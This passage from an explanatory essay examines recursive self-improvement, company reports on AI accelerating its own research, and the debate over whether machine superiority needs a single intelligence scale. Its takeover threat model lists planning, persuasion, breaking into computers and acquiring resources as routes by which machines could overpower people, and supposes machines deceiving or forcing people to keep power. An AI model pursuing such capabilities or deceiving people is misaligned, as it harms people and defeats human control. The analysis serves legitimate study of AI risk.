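| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true sequence, where the likeliest rules disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three versions, the learner's rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so the learner couldn't tell from that fit whether the rule was right. The closed loop failed, as expected, because picking out one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and eight symbols supply at most eight bits. The other two versions succeeded because the true sequence supplied the missing information. The third also shows that choosing better questions makes each outside answer more informative, which is one way a more capable machine can learn more from the same number of experiments.

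Research on language models fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that systems use to judge their own changes, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. In their survey, systems with stronger checks showed stronger self-improvement. One study they cite found that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In another, nine models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy.

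Chen and colleagues also distinguish improvement against a fixed outside test from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system changes the test as well. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern the fixed kind. The open-ended kind is harder because a system that rewrites its own test could score higher and higher while getting worse at everything else. But a fixed test limits how far a system can improve, since a machine that plays chess perfectly has nothing more to gain from the rules of chess. Zenil and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion would require new tests as well as better scores, and that scientific discovery depends on working out what to measure.

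The title of their paper goes further and says the singularity is "not near" without symbolic model synthesis, which they define broadly as building explicit models, such as programs or equations, and testing them. A neural network that does this counts, and they note that leading developers already combine language models with such methods. So the mathematics rules out improvement by pure imitation, but it doesn't support a prediction about when machines that write and test programs will stop improving.

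### What AI companies report

AI companies' development loops are not closed, because their models write code that runs or fails and propose training methods that experiments confirm or reject. The theorems therefore put no useful limit on these loops. How far AI is speeding up its own development is an empirical question, and reports from autumn 2026 differ on the answer.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which are weaker evidence than an experiment or a proof.

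METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research, with some uncertainty. Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

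Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more positive in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, a far broader category than Mahoney's closed program.

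The two statements from DeepMind can both be true. If each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, AI that doubles the amount of research only keeps progress steady. AI can also do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If it did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For the 12% of DeepMind's code changes that needed no human contribution, the same calculation gives about 1.14, an increase that would be hard to see in an index of capabilities. These comparisons are rough, because the two companies counted different things and AI also speeds up the work that people lead. But they show how the work that still needs people limits the speedup. Even if AI did 90% of the work instantly, research could go only ten times as fast until people handed over some of the remaining 10%.

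## Does machine superiority over humans require a single scale?

Some critics reject the idea of superintelligence because it seems to assume a single scale of intelligence, and they don't think there is one. They argue that if minds cannot be ranked from less to more intelligent, then "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and neither does "intelligence explosion". Others reply that a machine could outdo people at the tasks that matter without being higher on any scale.

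### The case against one dimension

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) reviews the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that an AI with human-level intelligence would probably soon become, or lead to, a vastly more intelligent one. Davis objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional and potentially infinite quantity, even writing differential equations for it. Bostrom would presumably call this a simplification, but Davis thinks the prediction that AI intelligence will rise rapidly depends on this assumption.

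Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, observes that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. He infers that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to average human than from average human to Einstein. Davis accepts the observation but not the inference. Scientists know less about the rare processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those all people share, so the smaller gap could take longer to close. Faster hardware would not necessarily help, because a machine that runs ten times as fast can only do what the slower one could do given ten times as long.

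Davis also denies that more intelligence must bring more power. Bostrom attributes humans' enormous physical power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might therefore have no control over people, just as elephants have none over mice, even though an elephant's brain weighs roughly 10,000 times as much as a mouse's.

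The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, compares the single scale to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. Biologists now draw a branching tree, and Kelly thinks intelligence branches in the same way. No existing measure ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but doubts that any one system will do everything better, because improving a design in one respect means sacrificing another. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

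Kelly also criticises "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists 1,000 times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells do. He concedes that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

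Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues that intelligence depends on a whole situation, including a body, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence, and people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory whose other machines can't keep up. In *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview, he calls recursive self-improvement "a real thing" but expects each improvement to make another part of the system the bottleneck.

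The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more recent version in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They imagine scoring a system on every type of task and combining the results. If one formula gives it an intelligence of 3.56, another about as plausible will give a very different figure. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. One such error doesn't show that a system is weak overall, just as optical illusions don't show that people are. Nor does a high score on an IQ test show that a system is strong overall.

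### Replies that give up the scale

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, defended Bostrom in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, arguing that he never claims that intelligence can be infinite or that it would make a machine omnipotent. This answers only part of the objection, because a quantity can be one-dimensional without being infinite. Davis had also already allowed, in a footnote, for limits such as the finite size of the universe.

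Yudkowsky and Soares, who cite Davis, deny that intelligence is a single number. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also accept that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

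The two animal comparisons are compatible. A human brain is only about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but no such power over them. So brain size is a poor guide to power, and particular abilities such as language, toolmaking and passing on knowledge matter much more. Kelly's squirrel is another example, since its memory for acorns doesn't help it when people build a road through the wood.

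The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large gap in power is possible without a single scale, but not that one is likely between machines and people. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objects to treating AI as a separate species. The comparison also leaves out that people facing a powerful machine would have other machines to help them, while chimpanzees had no human technology to use against humans.

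Kelly's argument from trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because trade-offs are unavoidable only when resources are fixed. A larger machine can have more of everything, and a general system can call on specialised programs. Kelly also asks for evidence that people are not already at the upper limit of intelligence. His own examples, calculators and search engines, show that people are far from the limit in arithmetic and memory.

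In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky repeatedly asks whether an argument against superhuman AI would also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, like humans, depend on their bodies and environment, and nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never walk on the Moon. The range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, because all people have nearly the same brain design. If a new ability needed ten genetic parts and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so evolution would have little chance to favour the combination.

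Chollet's essay also uses the no-free-lunch theorem to deny that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky answers that some predictors are still more general than others in a world with patterns, and illustrates this with coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so the probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row. The rules can be compared by adding up log₂(1/*p*) bits for each prediction, where *p* is the probability the rule gave to what happened. A lower total is better.

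| Result of 200 tosses | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 146 heads in no particular order | 168 bits | 172 bits |
| 14 heads in no particular order | 358 bits | 78 bits |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated throughout | 282 bits | 188 bits |

Neither rule is better in every case. The fixed rule is better when 73% happens to be right, but only by 4 bits, while Laplace's rule is better by 280 and 94 bits in the other two cases. A person would do even better on the last sequence, after noticing the pattern. "More general" therefore describes a real difference between these predictors, even though they don't form a total order. The comparison is easy only because the gains and losses are so unequal. It would be harder for two learners with different specialities, which might each win by a wide margin on half the tasks.

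Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as evidence that a machine can overtake accumulated human culture. In three days it surpassed what generations of human players had worked out. In Go, however, the winner is clear as soon as a game ends, while a new drug or a business plan may take years to test. Chollet's bottlenecks matter much more for such tasks. Yudkowsky allows for this and guesses that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress only 50 times. That would still be a very large change, so an intelligence explosion limited by bottlenecks could still do harm.

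### Capacities that rise together

Chalmers restates the argument for an explosion by replacing the word "intelligence" with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is some capacity that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces an increase in H. For example, G could be programming ability and H some type of reasoning. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, each machine can build a better one, and H rises along with G.

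Suppose programming ability, G, grows by 10% per generation. It passes 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. If G must increase 1,000-fold for H to increase 100-fold, H reaches 100 times the human level in the 73rd generation.

This version doesn't need a single scale for minds, but it does need one for G. Because Chalmers's condition is about ratios, a logarithmic rescaling of G can make it fail, just as it could for intelligence. It would be simpler to choose a level of performance, such as designing a working chip without help, and ask whether some machine in the chain reaches it.

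Chalmers treats how strongly the two capacities correlate as a substantive open question. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability will rise with G than that the capacity for happiness will, and he warns that correlations found among people may not hold in machines. But the argument requires them to hold in only one type of system. G can also help indirectly, by improving a machine's ability to create other systems that have H. For example, a program that could not see or walk might write the software for a robot that does both.

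Thorstad objects that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on assumptions about growth that they don't support well enough. Replacing intelligence with programming ability doesn't remove this objection, because that ability would also have to keep growing.

### Superiority on a stated set of tasks

A still weaker premise needs neither a common scale nor continued growth. It compares a machine with people task by task, as Good did in defining an ultraintelligent machine. To use it in an argument, someone has to take four steps:

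1. List the tasks, and state how much time, money and equipment each side may use.
2. Choose the people to compare the machine with, such as average adults, the best specialists, or large organisations.
3. Check that the machine does at least as well as those people on every task in the list and better on at least one.
4. Give a reason why superiority on these tasks would lead to the predicted outcome.

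The first three steps establish dominance across a list of tasks, so the tasks need no weights or common unit. The proof that no agent dominates another over all computable environments doesn't rule this out, because the list is finite and excludes environments that have no bearing on the outcome. The claim that machines are *far* better also requires a separate, meaningful measure for each task, such as hours, cost or number of errors.

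The fourth step is a claim about how the world works, and different conclusions need different lists.

| Conclusion | Tasks that must be on the list | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could replace people in an occupation | Everything essential to the job, including any physical and social work | Machines are affordable, and customers and the law accept them |
| Machines could take over AI research | Programming and running experiments, but also choosing questions and judging results | Enough chips and energy are available |
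| Machines could overpower people | Planning, persuasion, breaking into computers, and acquiring and defending resources | Machines have the opportunity and pursue goals that conflict with people's |
| Machine intelligence will grow without limit | No finite list is enough | Machines keep finding improvements, and physics allows them |

The list of tasks used to define machine superiority can easily be too long. Humans don't outperform squirrels at every task, but they still control what happens to squirrels. A machine could likewise take over AI research without being able to tie a shoelace. Requiring superiority at everything people can do would then miss the point at which machines became able to cause the outcome in question.

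Leaving out a single essential task can be just as misleading. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and people succeed at each step 80% of the time. A machine succeeds 99.9% of the time at nine steps but only 10% of the time at the last. People complete the whole project in 10.7% of attempts and the machine in 9.9%, even though the machine is much better at nine of the ten steps. If a person does the last step, the two together succeed in 79% of attempts. A weakness at one task therefore protects people only if the machine can't hire someone, buy a tool or write a program to make up for it.

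Machine superiority depends just as much on which people the machine is compared with. Davis doubts that a superintelligence could easily outwit eight billion people acting together, and beating each of them individually would not show that it could. Yudkowsky points to a chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of players who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. The game shows that large groups can combine their abilities badly. But it is weak evidence about a conflict between a machine and humanity, because chess allows only one move at a time, whereas billions of people can work on many things at once.

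Definitions of AGI also differ, as Goldfeder and colleagues show in their classification, in whether a system must already perform the tasks or only be able to learn them. The ability to learn may be enough for long-term forecasts, but a claim about what machines could do this year also depends on how long the learning takes and whether the machine can get the necessary practice.

### The uneven record of late 2026

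AI abilities in late 2026 fit the critics' view that minds are uneven. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, two problems that specialists had not resolved in more than 20 years. On these problems, the models surpassed everyone who had tried. Mathematics is the subject in which thinkism comes closest to being true, since a proof needs no physical experiment and a computer can check it.

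The results are much weaker where success is hard to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use verifiable tasks. In their own first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by agents running on leading models. This fits METR's experience with the AI tests that models designed, none of which its staff found useful.

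On this evidence, the list of tasks for taking over AI research is still incomplete. The evidence is limited, because a rejection shows that a paper fell short of a standard but not how quickly the next model will approach it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They also distinguish what AI can do from how it changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kelly makes a similar argument, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether the trials could become faster.

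Robots are also behind. In August 2026 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference that poor generalisation was the biggest bottleneck for AI in robots, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). This means robots have trouble applying what they have learned to new situations. Wang sells robots, so he has little reason to exaggerate their faults, though Unitree is also developing AI models to fix this one.

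Goldfeder and colleagues connect this kind of unevenness with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess comparatively easy, while the opposite is true for people. They also mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

LeCun, who argued with Hassabis about whether people have general intelligence, blames the type of model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on his talk at the RAISE summit in July, where he explained why he considers large language models a dead end. His company is instead building "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. The difficulties with robots are consistent with his view, but a shortage of training data about physical tasks could also explain them. His company also has a commercial interest in world models.

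How much these weaknesses matter depends on the conclusion. A machine that can't make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen can't replace a café worker, but it might still take over AI research, which happens mostly on computers. To hold power against people's will, machines would also need to keep power stations and chip factories running, either with robots or by paying, deceiving or forcing people to do the work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds and AI systems have different architectures. A human advantage at recognising strawberries would limit machines much less than one at choosing which experiments to run.
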